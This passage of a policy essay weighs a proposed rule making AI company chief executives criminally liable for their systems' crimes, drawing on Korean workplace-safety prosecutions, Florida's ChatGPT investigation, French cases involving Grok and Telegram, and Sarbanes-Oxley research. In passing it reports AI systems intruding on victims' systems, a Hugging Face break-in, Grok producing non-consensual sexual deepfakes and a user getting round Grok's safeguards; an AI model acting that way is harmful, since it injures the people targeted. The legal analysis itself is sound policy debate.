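Some of the bereaved thought four years was far too short. Lim (2026), in *Bereaved families protest Supreme Court's decision*, describes a mother weeping outside the court and reports that families were considering a constitutional complaint.

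### Many convictions, few prison terms

Park's sentence is unusual because he has to serve it. *Nine in Ten Get Suspended Sentences Even When Someone Dies* (Jang, 2026) gives court figures from the start of the Act to June 2026. Trial courts had ruled on 228 defendants, including companies. They sentenced 107 people to prison but suspended 98 of the sentences, so only nine people had to serve theirs. They fined another 75 defendants and acquitted 16. Of the 85 executives whose cases were final, three had received an unsuspended prison term.

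The higher courts dismissed 35 of the 49 appeals they decided in that period. Companies with final convictions paid an average fine of 98 million won (about $74,000), or 2% of the maximum.

Sentences were often light even after repeated deaths. Five workers had died at a SeAH Besteel steel plant since the Act took effect. Kim Dong-wook (2026) reports in *Suspended Sentence for Former SeAH Besteel Chief* that in November 2026 a court gave the company's former chief executive two years in prison, suspended for three years. The plant's former manager received the same sentence.

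Cases also take a long time. In August 2025 the National Assembly Research Service, which advises South Korea's parliament, reviewed all 1,252 cases up to then. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*, the authorities were still investigating 917 of them. A court did not rule on the chairman of Sampyo Industries until February 2026, four years after a quarry collapse that happened two days after the Act took effect. The chief executives of SeAH Besteel and of SPL, a bakery company where a worker died in 2022, had both left their posts by the time courts sentenced them.

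The nine prison sentences amount to less than 1% of those 1,252 cases, though that share may rise as investigators finish more of them. Even a 5% chance of conviction did not change the hypothetical release decision. A suspended sentence still brings the disgrace of a conviction and the strain of a trial, so the Korean threat is stronger than the prison figures alone suggest, but it is much weaker than the Act's minimum penalty implies.

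Removing the need to prove fault would probably not send many more executives to prison. Courts acquitted only 7% of defendants, so difficulty in proving neglect seldom kept executives out of prison once a case reached judgment. Even when prosecutors proved neglect, judges mostly suspended the sentence, and they would hardly be harsher to an executive who had neglected nothing. Strict liability might shorten investigations, since nobody would have to reconstruct how the company managed safety. It would also allow charges in cases that prosecutors now drop for lack of evidence, which the court figures don't include.

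Harsher sentencing would be a more direct remedy. In September 2026 the Supreme Court's sentencing commission considered draft guidelines with a basic range of 18 months to four years for a death and up to 15 years in the worst cases, but it had set no date for adopting them. Parliament also passed a law on October 1 that allows penalties of up to 5% of a company's operating profit after three or more deaths in a year, according to Edaily's *Fines of 5% of Operating Profit After Three Deaths in a Year* (2026).

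### When the company has a safety chief

Under the Act, the person responsible is whoever represents and generally supervises the business, "or" whoever takes charge of safety in a corresponding way. Because of that "or", a company could hope to protect its chief executive by appointing a head of safety. Hwang (2024), in *Initial decisions on the Serious Accidents Punishment Act*, counts chief safety officers among those who can be liable. But in 2021 the government took the position that having such an officer would not exempt the chief executive, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presentation of 9 Mandatory Requirements*.

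Delegation helped the chairman of Sampyo. Prosecutors argued that he had condoned and ordered a dangerous way of digging to raise output. The court found too little evidence of this, and noted that a separate chief executive ran the company's safety organisation and its budget. It saw no sign that the chairman had interfered enough to stop the chief executive from doing his duty. Prosecutors appealed.

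In another case, a worker at an air-cargo company in Incheon died while repairing a towing tractor. A court acquitted the chief executive but gave the safety manager and a crew leader suspended sentences under other laws, according to Seoul Shinmun's *Company Head Acquitted After Worker Dies Repairing Tractor* (2026). The Act was supposed to end this pattern of convicting subordinates but not the chief executive.

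The Aricell judgment set out the first general test for when a safety chief can take on the chief executive's duty. Whatever their title, a safety chief can do so only if the chief executive has handed over comparable authority over safety, including the final decision on how to use the staff and money set aside for it. Courts must look at how often the chief executive gave instructions, approved decisions or otherwise intervened. Even when a safety chief meets the test, the chief executive remains responsible for matters that only the chief executive can decide. Nobody at Aricell met the test, so Park bore the duty alone.

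This legal test could also help prevent accidents, because a chief executive who wants protection from liability has to give the safety chief real power. An AI company under a similar law might let its head of safety halt a test or refuse to release a model. If the chief executive kept the final say on the release date, she would remain answerable for it. Under the chief-executive rule, delegation could never protect her, so she would have no reason to appoint a scapegoat. She would have a reason to give a good safety chief power only if she expected it to prevent crimes.

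### Did fewer workers die?

South Korea's rate of fatal workplace accidents was falling long before the Act. It fell from 15.56 per 100,000 insured workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021, according to *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022). Deaths would therefore need to fall faster after 2022 than they did before to suggest that the Act is working.

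There was no such fall in the longest-running official count, which covers deaths for which families received insurance benefits. It was 882 in 2020 and 828 in 2021, then 827 in 2024 and 872 in 2025. The last figure comes from Yonhap News Agency's *Deaths from occupational accidents rose by 16 to 605 last year* (2026), which attributes most of the rise in 2025 to approvals for "labor providers", a group separate from ordinary employees. The count records a death in the year officials approve the claim, which may be later than the year of the accident.

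A newer count covers deaths that officials investigate because the employer may have broken safety law. It began in 2022, so it has no figures from before the Act. NewsTomato's *Workplace Deaths in the 300s for the First Time* (2026) gives the totals for the first nine months of each year:

| January to September | Investigated deaths |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 510 |
| 2023 | 459 |
| 2024 | 443 |
| 2025 | 457 |
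| 2026 | 366 |

Because the Act took effect in stages, researchers can make a better comparison. They can take the change in deaths at firms the Act covers and subtract the change at firms it does not cover, a method known as difference-in-differences. The result is the Act's effect if deaths in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Early results were discouraging. According to *Fewer workers die at industrial sites*, larger workplaces had 12 fewer deaths in 2023 than in 2022, but a labour ministry official attributed the overall fall to workplaces with fewer than 50 employees, which the Act did not yet cover. Deaths rose on large construction sites, which it did cover. However, some small firms may have prepared early for January 2024, when the Act would begin to cover them, and that would make its effect look smaller than it was.

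The figures for 2025 look better for the Act. Yonhap's totals and yearly changes make it possible to work out the deaths at workplaces of each size:

| Size of workplace | Covered by the Act | Deaths in 2024 | Deaths in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more employees | Since 2022 | 250 | 254 |
| 5 to 49 | Since 2024 | 187 | 177 |
| Fewer than 5 | No | 152 | 174 |

Deaths fell by 5% in the group that had just come under the Act and rose by 14% in the exempt group. The Research Service had likewise found a significant drop only at workplaces with five to 49 employees. But the numbers are small. If deaths were independent of each other, chance alone would commonly move the middle figure by about 19 from one year to the next, and it moved by 10. The death toll from the Aricell fire was larger than any of the changes between these two columns. The smallest businesses may also differ from the rest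 in ways unrelated to the law.

A slump in construction also makes the law's effect harder to judge. Many of the deaths happen in that industry, where the number of new building projects fell by about 24% in 2023 and 6% in 2024, according to Bizhankook. With fewer people working on building sites, deaths could fall even if the law had no effect.

Workplace deaths dropped most in 2026, four years after the Act took effect. The labour ministry credited its own campaign, begun in September 2025, which increased inspections of dangerous workplaces and helped small sites. Kim Yong-hun (2026), in *Workplace Deaths Down 20%, but Manufacturing Goes the Other Way*, reports that deaths from falls dropped from 199 to 124 in the first nine months, which accounts for most of the improvement. Officials had concentrated on roofing and other work at height. Construction deaths dropped 29%, which a slump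 cannot explain, because the industry had 4% to 5% fewer workers than a year earlier but more sites.

The timing suggests that inspections had more effect than the threat of prison, though the two may work together. A chief executive probably takes an inspector's warning more seriously when ignoring it could lead to prison. The president had also declared a "war" on workplace accidents, and executives of large companies may have feared his attention as much as that of the courts.

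Research on other corporate offences has had similar results. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), a systematic review by the criminologist Sally Simpson and colleagues, pooled studies of what stops companies and their managers from breaking the law. It found little consistent evidence that laws or punishments work on their own, and better evidence for combinations of measures, such as inspections and advice backed by penalties. A 2016 version of the analysis reached a similar conclusion. Many of the studies had weak designs, and few tested jailing chief executives, so the review supports combining measures more than it supports any particular sentence.

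### Lawyers, paperwork and safety budgets

A chief executive who fears prison can spend money on preventing accidents or on preparing a defence. For years, many Korean companies spent more on legal responses and compensation after accidents than on preventing them, according to Edaily's *As Punishment of CEOs Grows, Safety Budgets Outpace R&D* (2026). As the legal risk and costs rose, companies began to increase their safety budgets faster than their research budgets. This is some evidence that the threat changed behaviour, although a larger budget does not necessarily make a factory safer.

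Law firms found new business. The Asia Business Daily's *Even with Family Agreement, 'If Like This' Imprisonment Possible* covered one large firm's seminar on how to respond to a serious accident. Good legal advice may save lives, as when a lawyer tells a client that its factory needs a fire plan. But writing a plan costs less than carrying it out, and Aricell's unused risk assessments show what can happen when a company does only the paperwork.

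The design of the Act makes this more tempting. The Act borrowed from British law the idea that each company should build a safety system to suit its own risks, according to a 2025 study by the research institute of the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions. This lets a battery maker deal with lithium and a builder deal with scaffolding, but officials then have to judge each system on its merits. Drafters of an AI law would face the same choice between detailed rules, which could soon be out of date, and a general duty to manage risk, which could produce thick policy documents that nobody follows.

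Unions and bereaved families think the authorities have been too soft. At a 2023 forum, Lee Yong-gwan, a campaigner whose son had been a television producer, accused businesses of trying to weaken the law and spare executives from punishment instead of protecting workers (*Forum on the First Year of the Serious Accidents Punishment Act*, 2023). *Four Years Confirmed for Aricell Chief* (Choi Kyung-rim, 2026) reports that labour groups feared judges would use the Aricell ruling to justify light sentences.

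According to The Asia Business Daily, the Korea Employers Federation reviewed the first 31 rulings, 29 of which were convictions, and called for the law to be revised because employers' duties and the test for causation were still in dispute. The complaint about unclear duties has some merit, as the dispute over Aricell's exits shows. It also counts against the chief-executive rule, which would give executives no list of duties they could meet to stay out of prison.

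Kim Jihee, a lawyer at the firm Barun, took a position between the two. She thought the Act had made chief executives feel responsible for safety, but that criminal punishment alone could not correct poor precautions, and she suggested stronger civil liability. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Uptick in workplace fatalities wrongfoots Lee's 'war on industrial accidents'* (2025) cites experts who warned that harsher penalties alone would not reduce accidents at small sites that lack the staff or money to improve safety.

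### How far the evidence carries over to AI

Korean inspectors know the main causes of workplace deaths. Falls caused more than two-fifths of the deaths in the first nine months of 2025, and an inspector can see whether a roof has a guard rail. Nobody has a comparable list of dangers and precautions for AI agents. The threat of prison works best on executives who know what to do but have put it off, such as the head of a factory without a fire plan. Some AI precautions are already as clear as having a fire plan, such as running existing monitors during dangerous tests.

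Serious AI crimes may resemble factory explosions more than falls, with a few events doing most of the harm. In the first nine months of 2026, South Korea had 17 fatal fires and explosions, down from 21 a year earlier, but the number of people killed in them rose from 26 to 38. One fire in Daejeon killed 14. With harm this concentrated, a year with few deaths is weak evidence that a law is working. South Korea has hundreds of workplace deaths a year and still cannot clearly measure the Act's effect, so a country with a handful of AI crimes could take decades to find out whether its own law works.

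Crimes committed by AI systems would also be harder to detect than workplace deaths, which companies can rarely hide. The victims of an AI agent's intrusion may not notice it, as Anthropic's disclosures showed. Under an AI law, some cases would therefore be missed before they reached the stage where problems begin in the Korean system.

If an AI law covered only the developers of the most capable models, a small team of specialists could inspect them all regularly, because there are few such developers. No ministry can do that for 837,000 small firms. A law that covered every deployer would lose this advantage. The furniture retailer would then be in the same position as a Korean workshop with ten employees, whose owner may fear prison but cannot afford an expert to tell him what is wrong.

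## Prosecutors and chatbot output in Florida and France

Prosecutors in Florida and France have been investigating technology companies under existing law over users' crimes and chatbot output, and Florida's attorney general wants a broader law. No court appears to have convicted an executive in any of these cases. The chief-executive rule would make the head of a chatbot company responsible for conversations with millions of strangers, a few of whom are planning crimes, whereas the owner of a Korean workshop is responsible for deaths in his own business. Critics object that the rule reaches too far, because almost every head of a chatbot company would be guilty of something.

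### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, the accused, faces two counts of first-degree murder, and prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). A year after the shooting, Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI because prosecutors had read Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). The chief-executive rule also depends on whether the AI system's conduct would be a crime if a person had done it.

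In the hours and minutes before the attack, Ikner asked ChatGPT when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to get media attention, according to *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026). OpenAI's spokeswoman told Schneider that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available online and had not encouraged anything illegal.

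Uthmeier's office subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on users' threats and on reporting crimes, and charts listing its executives and senior managers on three dates. The office soon widened its investigation to include the killing of two University of South Florida doctoral students. The suspect allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and whether neighbours could hear a gunshot, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). By early December, Florida did not appear to have charged OpenAI or anyone who works there.

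In June, Florida filed a separate civil suit against Sam Altman and OpenAI, alleging that they had ignored safety warnings and deceived the public about ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). A federal judge returned the case to the state courts in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Florida asked for an order to halt the development of OpenAI's models (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The suit alleges wrongdoing by Altman himself and could cost him money, but it cannot result in a criminal conviction.

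### What it takes to be an accomplice

The attorney general's release explains that under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. The release does not mention the helper's state of mind, but Florida's standard jury instructions require that the helper consciously intended the crime to take place.

Just Security identifies three signs of such intent in the Backpage and FedEx prosecutions: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company had built its business around them. Only the level of detail counts against OpenAI at all. Telling a man when a particular campus is busiest is more specific help than delivering his parcels, as FedEx would. But ChatGPT would give the same answer to a student trying to avoid crowds, and OpenAI did not design it to attract criminals.

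The Supreme Court took a similar view of civil liability in 2023, when it ruled on a suit by victims of terrorism who accused Twitter of helping the Islamic State. It held that a company must have taken a conscious and culpable part in the wrongdoing, and that offering everyone a service that some people misuse is not enough. It would be odd if a prosecutor could send someone to prison on weaker evidence than a plaintiff needs to win damages.

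Under the chief-executive rule, the court would imagine that a person had answered Ikner's questions, and OpenAI's own intentions would not matter. Someone who had told a stranger how many victims attract media attention, and then when the campus was busiest, ought to have been alarmed. If that person kept answering, they behaved very badly, but they may not have wanted anyone to die. Without that intent, they would not be guilty of murder as an accomplice, so Uthmeier's remark is wrong unless the transcripts contain more than the published questions suggest.

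A legislature could require less than intent. New York's lesser crime of facilitation, for example, covers someone who thinks he is probably helping a criminal and whose help is in fact used. If lawmakers used that standard in the chief-executive rule, Ikner's questions might be enough to convict Altman. Most chatbot answers that help criminals would not be crimes under the ordinary law of complicity, so the objection that the rule covers too much would be much weaker if lawmakers kept that law.

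Uthmeier also argues that the questions should at least have led OpenAI to alert the police. American law seldom punishes people for failing to report somebody else's plans. OpenAI argues in a civil suit over the shooting that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Florida's proposed law

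On September 8, Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. The law would cover any business that owns, controls or distributes such a system, including one with practical control over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. In the furniture case, both the retailer and its AI supplier could therefore be liable.

It is less clear which acts the law would cover. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* refers to a product that "participates" in a crime. State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable* describes systems "involved" in one, and FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026) describes products that people use to "facilitate" one. A map can facilitate a burglary without participating in it, so the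 final wording could determine whether the law covers few conversations or many.

According to The Capitolist, Uthmeier's office also did not specify what knowledge, intent or involvement a prosecutor would have to prove. The proposed law might impose strict liability on companies or add little to existing law.

The penalties would include fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and possibly a suspension of business in Florida. Uthmeier conceded that a company cannot be imprisoned, but said his office was looking at how far executives were involved. Perry reports that he wanted to know what they had designed, what they had intended and how much they knew. A prosecutor using the chief-executive rule would not need to ask these questions about personal fault.

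Uthmeier's office had not drafted the bill when he announced it, and legislators cannot consider it before March 2027 unless there is a special session. He should still be in office to promote it. Governor Ron DeSantis appointed him, and voters kept him in office on November 3, according to *Republican James Uthmeier wins Florida attorney general's race* (Soule, 2026).

### Musk and Durov in France

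France has gone further than Florida in pursuing technology executives personally, although its criminal code starts from the principle that people are liable only for their own conduct. French courts have long convicted heads of businesses when employees break safety regulations, but they treat the breach as the employer's own failure to enforce the rules. Employers can usually avoid liability by showing that they had delegated enforcement to someone with the competence, authority and means to carry it out.

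The investigation of Elon Musk's platform X began in 2025 with complaints about its algorithms. In January 2026 two members of parliament complained that Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI runs on X, had created and published thousands of sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images) of people who had not consented. Prosecutors added the complaint to the X case and noted that the offence carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. The investigation also covers sexualised images of children and Holocaust denial, which is a crime in France. Police searched X's Paris office in February, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026).

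Prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, as people who had managed the platform in law or in practice. Musk did not appear on April 20. On May 7 the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). If they ignore another summons, the judges can issue a warrant that also places them under formal investigation.

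To place a suspect under formal investigation, a judge has to find serious or consistent evidence that the suspect took part in an offence. English-language newspapers often call this a preliminary charge, but the judge can still drop the case before trial. Musk had apparently not been placed under formal investigation by late August. Johanna Brousse, the vice-prosecutor who heads the Paris cybercrime section, was then still calling for it in a forthcoming book, according to Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk*. X has called the investigation politically motivated.

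French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder and chief executive of the messaging service Telegram, near Paris in August 2024, and judges placed him under formal investigation four days later. The most serious allegation was complicity in running a platform that enabled organised groups to make illegal transactions, which carries up to ten years in prison. Others concerned drug dealing, fraud and images of child abuse on Telegram. The judges set bail at €5 million and barred him from leaving France. They later relaxed the travel ban and lifted it in November 2025, while the investigation continued. Durov has argued that a chief executive should not face charges for what other people do on his platform.

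The case against Durov rested on more than criminals' use of Telegram. Prosecutors complained that the company hardly ever answered investigators' requests for information, and they alleged that he had refused to hand it over. French law requires an accomplice to help knowingly, and a chief executive who has ignored many official warnings will find it hard to claim he didn't know. The theory is closer to the case against John Park, the supermarket president who had received letters from the FDA about rats at his company, than to the chief-executive rule.

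The Grok case fits the rule better because Grok made the images itself. If a customer asks an artist for an illegal picture and the artist draws it, both can be guilty. xAI has tried to put the responsibility on users. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports that in July the company sued a user it accused of getting round Grok's safeguards to produce illegal images. The argument that the user is responsible is strongest when the request was disguised well enough to fool a human artist, but it fails when Grok carried out a plain request.

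| Who | Main allegation | Stage reached | Criminal conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, in Florida | ChatGPT helped a gunman | Criminal investigation | None |
| Sam Altman, in Florida | Deceiving the public about ChatGPT's safety | Civil lawsuit | Not possible in a civil case |
| Elon Musk, in France | Responsibility for illegal material and practices on X, including Grok's images | Prosecutor has requested formal investigation | None |
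| Pavel Durov, in France | Complicity in users' crimes and refusal to cooperate | Formal investigation | None |

### Twenty crimes a day

Suppose people have two billion conversations a day with one company's chatbot, and in one of every hundred million, the chatbot does something that would be a crime if a person did it. That makes 20 such acts a day, or 7,300 a year.

The example's volume is roughly realistic. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day. A conversation usually contains several messages, but the number of users has grown since then. The crime rate is a guess, and it matters more. One crime per million conversations would mean 730,000 crimes a year. One in ten billion, a hundredth of the rate in the original example, would still mean 73, and the chief executive could go to prison every year even though the chatbot might be the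 safest in the world.

Prosecutors could not bring 7,300 cases a year against one person. If they brought five, they would be choosing one crime in every 1,460. Under the statute, the chief executive would be guilty of all of them, and her competitors would be guilty of their own systems' crimes, so prosecutors would have to decide whom to charge without guidance from the law.

This would also weaken the rule as a deterrent. If prosecutors bring about five cases a year whatever she does, a safeguard that cuts the number of crimes from 7,300 to 3,650 does not lower her risk of prosecution. Staying on good terms with prosecutors might protect her more. The incentive to prevent crimes would return if prosecutors charged only the companies with the worst records, but the rule would not require that.

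They would also have trouble finding out which companies those were. Most conversations stay private unless the police read a suspect's messages after a serious crime, as they did after both sets of killings in Florida. If a chatbot gives two angry men the same advice, and one commits murder while the other calms down, prosecutors will probably see only the murderer's conversation, even though the company behaved identically in both.

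### Whom would prosecutors choose?

Robert Jackson, then the US attorney general, warned federal prosecutors in 1940 that with so many crimes on the books, a prosecutor could pick a person he disliked and then search for an offence to pin on him. The chief-executive rule would make that search unnecessary, at least when the person ran a large AI company.

Uthmeier was campaigning for election when he opened his investigation. According to *Florida attorney general keeps seat he was appointed to, despite scandal* (Payne, 2026), he had made his name as an "aggressive culture warrior" who used his office for attention-grabbing disputes with organisations including the NFL and Planned Parenthood. This does not show that he is treating OpenAI unfairly, since two people had died on campus and any serious investigator would want to see the company's policies on threats. But the chief-executive rule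 would give the same power to a prosecutor who had no such reason, and the executive could not defend herself by showing that her company had been careful.

She would also have to worry about many prosecutors, because a national chatbot would commit crimes in every state. After the July intrusion, for example, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) joined other states in a letter to OpenAI and then sent its own subpoena. The United States has more than 2,000 local prosecutors' offices, and voters elect most of the people who run them. A chief executive who satisfied prosecutors in 49 states could still face prison in the fiftieth. American courts allow a defendant to object that a prosecutor singled her out for an improper reason, but she has to prove both that reason and that others in her position were not prosecuted. She could easily name other chief executives whose chatbots had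 committed crimes, but proving why the prosecutor had picked her would be much harder.

French prosecutors are not elected, although a suspect's lawyers may complain if a prosecutor publishes a book about her struggle with him. Independent judges decide whether to place Musk under formal investigation, which is a useful check on prosecutors. Under the chief-executive rule, however, judges would have little to check, because once they were satisfied that Grok had made an illegal image, they would have to treat whoever ran the company as guilty.

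The rule would also increase the pressure to settle. FedEx's competitor UPS paid $40 million to settle similar allegations over online pharmacies, according to Just Security. FedEx could risk a trial because the prosecution had to prove what it knew and intended. A chief executive without that defence would probably accept almost any deal that kept her out of prison.

A prosecutor could use such a deal to obtain changes that no legislature had approved, such as changes to what a chatbot says about abortion, guns or an election. The chief executive would also be tempted to offer the company's money in exchange for her freedom. Shareholders would then pay for a settlement that mainly benefited her, and the threat of personal punishment would end in a corporate fine instead.

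### Booksellers and chatbots

The US Supreme Court considered strict criminal liability for people who distribute words in Smith v. California (1959). A Los Angeles ordinance made it a crime for a bookseller to stock an obscene book, even if he did not know what was in it. The court struck the ordinance down because a bookseller at risk of jail would sell only the books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books as well. The court said that the state may hold a grocer liable for bad food without proving that he knew about it, but that freedom of speech prevents it from treating a bookseller the same way.

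This is a serious problem for using the food and drug cases as a model for chatbot output. A chief executive cannot read two billion conversations a day, so she would have the same reason to restrict them as the bookseller had to restrict his stock. Suppose her engineers build a filter that catches all 20 criminal conversations and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100,000. It would flag about 20,000 harmless conversations a day, or 1,000 for every criminal one. If the chatbot refused to continue those conversations, novelists, nurses and worried parents would lose answers they had a right to seek. If the company reported them to the police instead, as Uthmeier seems to want in cases like Ikner's, officers would have to sort through the reports and many innocent people would come under suspicion.

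The constitution's protection of speech does not cover every set of instructions. In 1997 an appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the free-speech argument, that it meant to help criminals. The case depended on that intent, whereas under the chief-executive rule an executive could be convicted without it.

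Whether a chatbot's output counts as speech is also unsettled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that it does, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Even if other judges agree with her, users have their own interest in receiving information, and the court in Smith was concerned about the reading public as well as the bookseller. None of this protects an AI agent that breaks into a server, because using model-written code to hack does not make the hacking speech.

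### How much each limit would remove

Discretion in enforcement is more dangerous under a law that nobody in the business can obey. Supporters can reply that discretion exists throughout criminal law, and that most people accept it when police do not stop every speeding driver or tax inspectors do not pursue every false return. But a driver who fears an unfair policeman can slow down, whereas the head of a large chatbot company could avoid guilt only by switching the chatbot off. The American food executives could at least argue in their defence that they had been powerless to prevent the violation.

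A better reply is to narrow the rule. A legislature could confine it to grave harm or to the AI system's own acts, or require a senior prosecutor to approve each case. To estimate the effect of each limit, suppose that the chatbot itself commits 5% of the 7,300 crimes, such as defrauding a customer, and helps users commit the rest. Suppose also that 1% of each kind lead to death or serious injury.

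| Limit | Crimes left each year | Florida State shooting | Grok's sexual images | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,300 | Covered if the answers amount to complicity | Covered | Covered |
| Death or serious injury only | 73 | Covered on the same condition | Not covered | Not covered |
| The AI system's own acts only | 365 | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| Both of these | About 4 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
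| Senior prosecutor's consent | 7,300 | Up to the prosecutor | Up to the prosecutor | Up to the prosecutor |

Limiting the rule to death or serious injury would exclude 99% of the crimes, including the Hugging Face break-in, but it would keep the hardest cases. In a case like the Florida shooting, a person inflicted the harm, and the chatbot may have contributed only a few ordinary facts. Lawmakers could add large financial losses or sexual images of children to the definition of grave harm, but each addition would give prosecutors more cases to choose from.

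Limiting the rule to the AI system's own acts would exclude fewer crimes but resolve more of the objections. The chief executive would no longer be an accomplice to strangers' crimes, and most of the free-speech problem would disappear. It would sometimes be hard to separate the system's own acts from its help with users' acts. Grok made its images because users asked for them, and an agent that buys a rifle for a murderer has both acted and helped. The number of cases would also grow as companies give agents more work. Even the assumed rate of one crime a day is far more than prosecutors could bring to court, so they would still choose which cases to pursue.

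With both limits, about four crimes a year would remain. Prosecutors could investigate all of them and would have to explain any they left out. The rule would cover an agent that shut down a hospital's computers and caused a patient's death. It would be much less open to political abuse, but it would do nothing about the frauds and break-ins that people have complained about so far.

A consent requirement doesn't change what counts as a crime, only who decides whether to prosecute. Requiring the state attorney general's consent would have made no difference in Florida, where the attorney general opened the investigation himself. Requiring the federal attorney general's consent would stop 50 states from acting separately, but it would concentrate the power in a political appointee at the Justice Department, which Dean Baker distrusts.

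Consent works better when prosecutors have to publish the factors that will guide their decision. In England and Wales, nobody can be tried for assisting a suicide without the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. In 2009 Britain's highest court ordered him to say what he would take into account, after Debbie Purdy, who had multiple sclerosis, asked whether her husband would be prosecuted for helping her travel abroad to die. Under a similar policy for AI crimes, prosecutors would presumably consider whether the chief executive had ignored warnings, removed safeguards or let the same crime happen repeatedly. Prosecutors who followed it would mostly charge careless executives. But they would judge carelessness privately, and an executive could not challenge that judgment before a jury, because the rule makes carelessness irrelevant to guilt.

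## What executives did when their personal risk rose

An AI company facing the chief-executive rule might withdraw useful services along with dangerous ones. Opponents call this loss of lawful activity a chilling effect. The effect is hard to test because nobody has tried the rule, but two American episodes offer some evidence of how executives react to personal risk. In 2002 Congress threatened chief executives with prison for certifying false accounts, and between 2020 and 2023 the authorities brought cases against the security chiefs of two technology companies. The laws involved punished people who knew of the wrong or were otherwise at fault. If these narrower threats made executives give up worthwhile activity, the chief-executive rule would probably make them give up more, though the rule is harsher and might have a chilling effect even if the narrower threats did not.

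### Signing the accounts on pain of prison

Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and finance chief of each publicly traded company to certify that its financial reports comply with the law and fairly present its condition. Under Title 18 of the U.S. Code, executives who certify a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements face up to ten years in prison, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully. Executives who sign a false report in good faith do not commit this offence. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried for false certification, although five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. His lawyers argued that the finance chiefs had deceived him, which would have been no defence under an accounting version of the chief-executive rule.

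The Act also changed the rules on company boards. Section 404 made companies document and test the procedures that keep their accounts accurate, and have an outside auditor check management's assessment. So if executives took fewer risks after 2002, fear of prison is only one possible reason.

Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter's *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* (2010) compared American companies with British and Canadian ones that had no US listing, using data from 1994 to 2006. Relative to the foreign companies, the American ones cut their capital and research spending after the Act, held more cash and had less volatile share prices. All three differences were statistically significant, so they were unlikely to be due to chance, but they were not necessarily large. The changes were greatest at large companies and at those that had spent heavily on research, and the leading AI developers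 fit both descriptions. The economists knew of no other cause specific to the United States, but could not rule one out.

Albuquerque and Zhu (2018), in *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?*, re-examined the comparison and found that the American decline began in 1999, three years before Congress passed the Act. They also compared 455 small companies. Those with more than $75 million of shares in public hands had to comply with Section 404 in 2004, while the rest had until the end of 2007. The companies that had to comply early increased their investment more than the others, and banks lent them more on easier terms.

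Gao and Zhang (2019), in *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation*, used the same $75 million cutoff and found that companies subject to Section 404 produced fewer patents and received fewer citations. This could fit with the other study's finding that investment rose if companies spent more but chose safer projects. The two studies are harder to reconcile for companies short of money, which had a larger drop in patents in this study and a larger increase in investment in the other.

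Neither result reveals much about the threat of prison, because chief executives on both sides of the $75 million line had to certify their accounts. The comparison in *Defensive Management* (Litvak, 2014) does include that threat, because the Act covers foreign companies whose shares trade on major US exchanges, but not those whose US shares trade only over the counter or in a private market for large institutions. Litvak matched each company with a similar one from the same country that had no US shares. After the Act, the companies it covered borrowed less, held more liquid assets and had steadier share prices, relative to the others. These changes were largest at fast-growing companies.

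| Comparison | Whose executives faced the certification offence | Risk-taking after the change |
|---|---|---|
| American with British and Canadian companies (Bargeron and colleagues) | The American companies' only | Fell, but perhaps from 1999 |
| Foreign companies on major US exchanges with other foreign companies (Litvak) | Those on major exchanges only | Fell |
| Investment by small American companies (Albuquerque and Zhu) | Both groups' | Did not fall |
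| Patents of companies above and below the line (Gao and Zhang) | Both groups' | Fewer patents |

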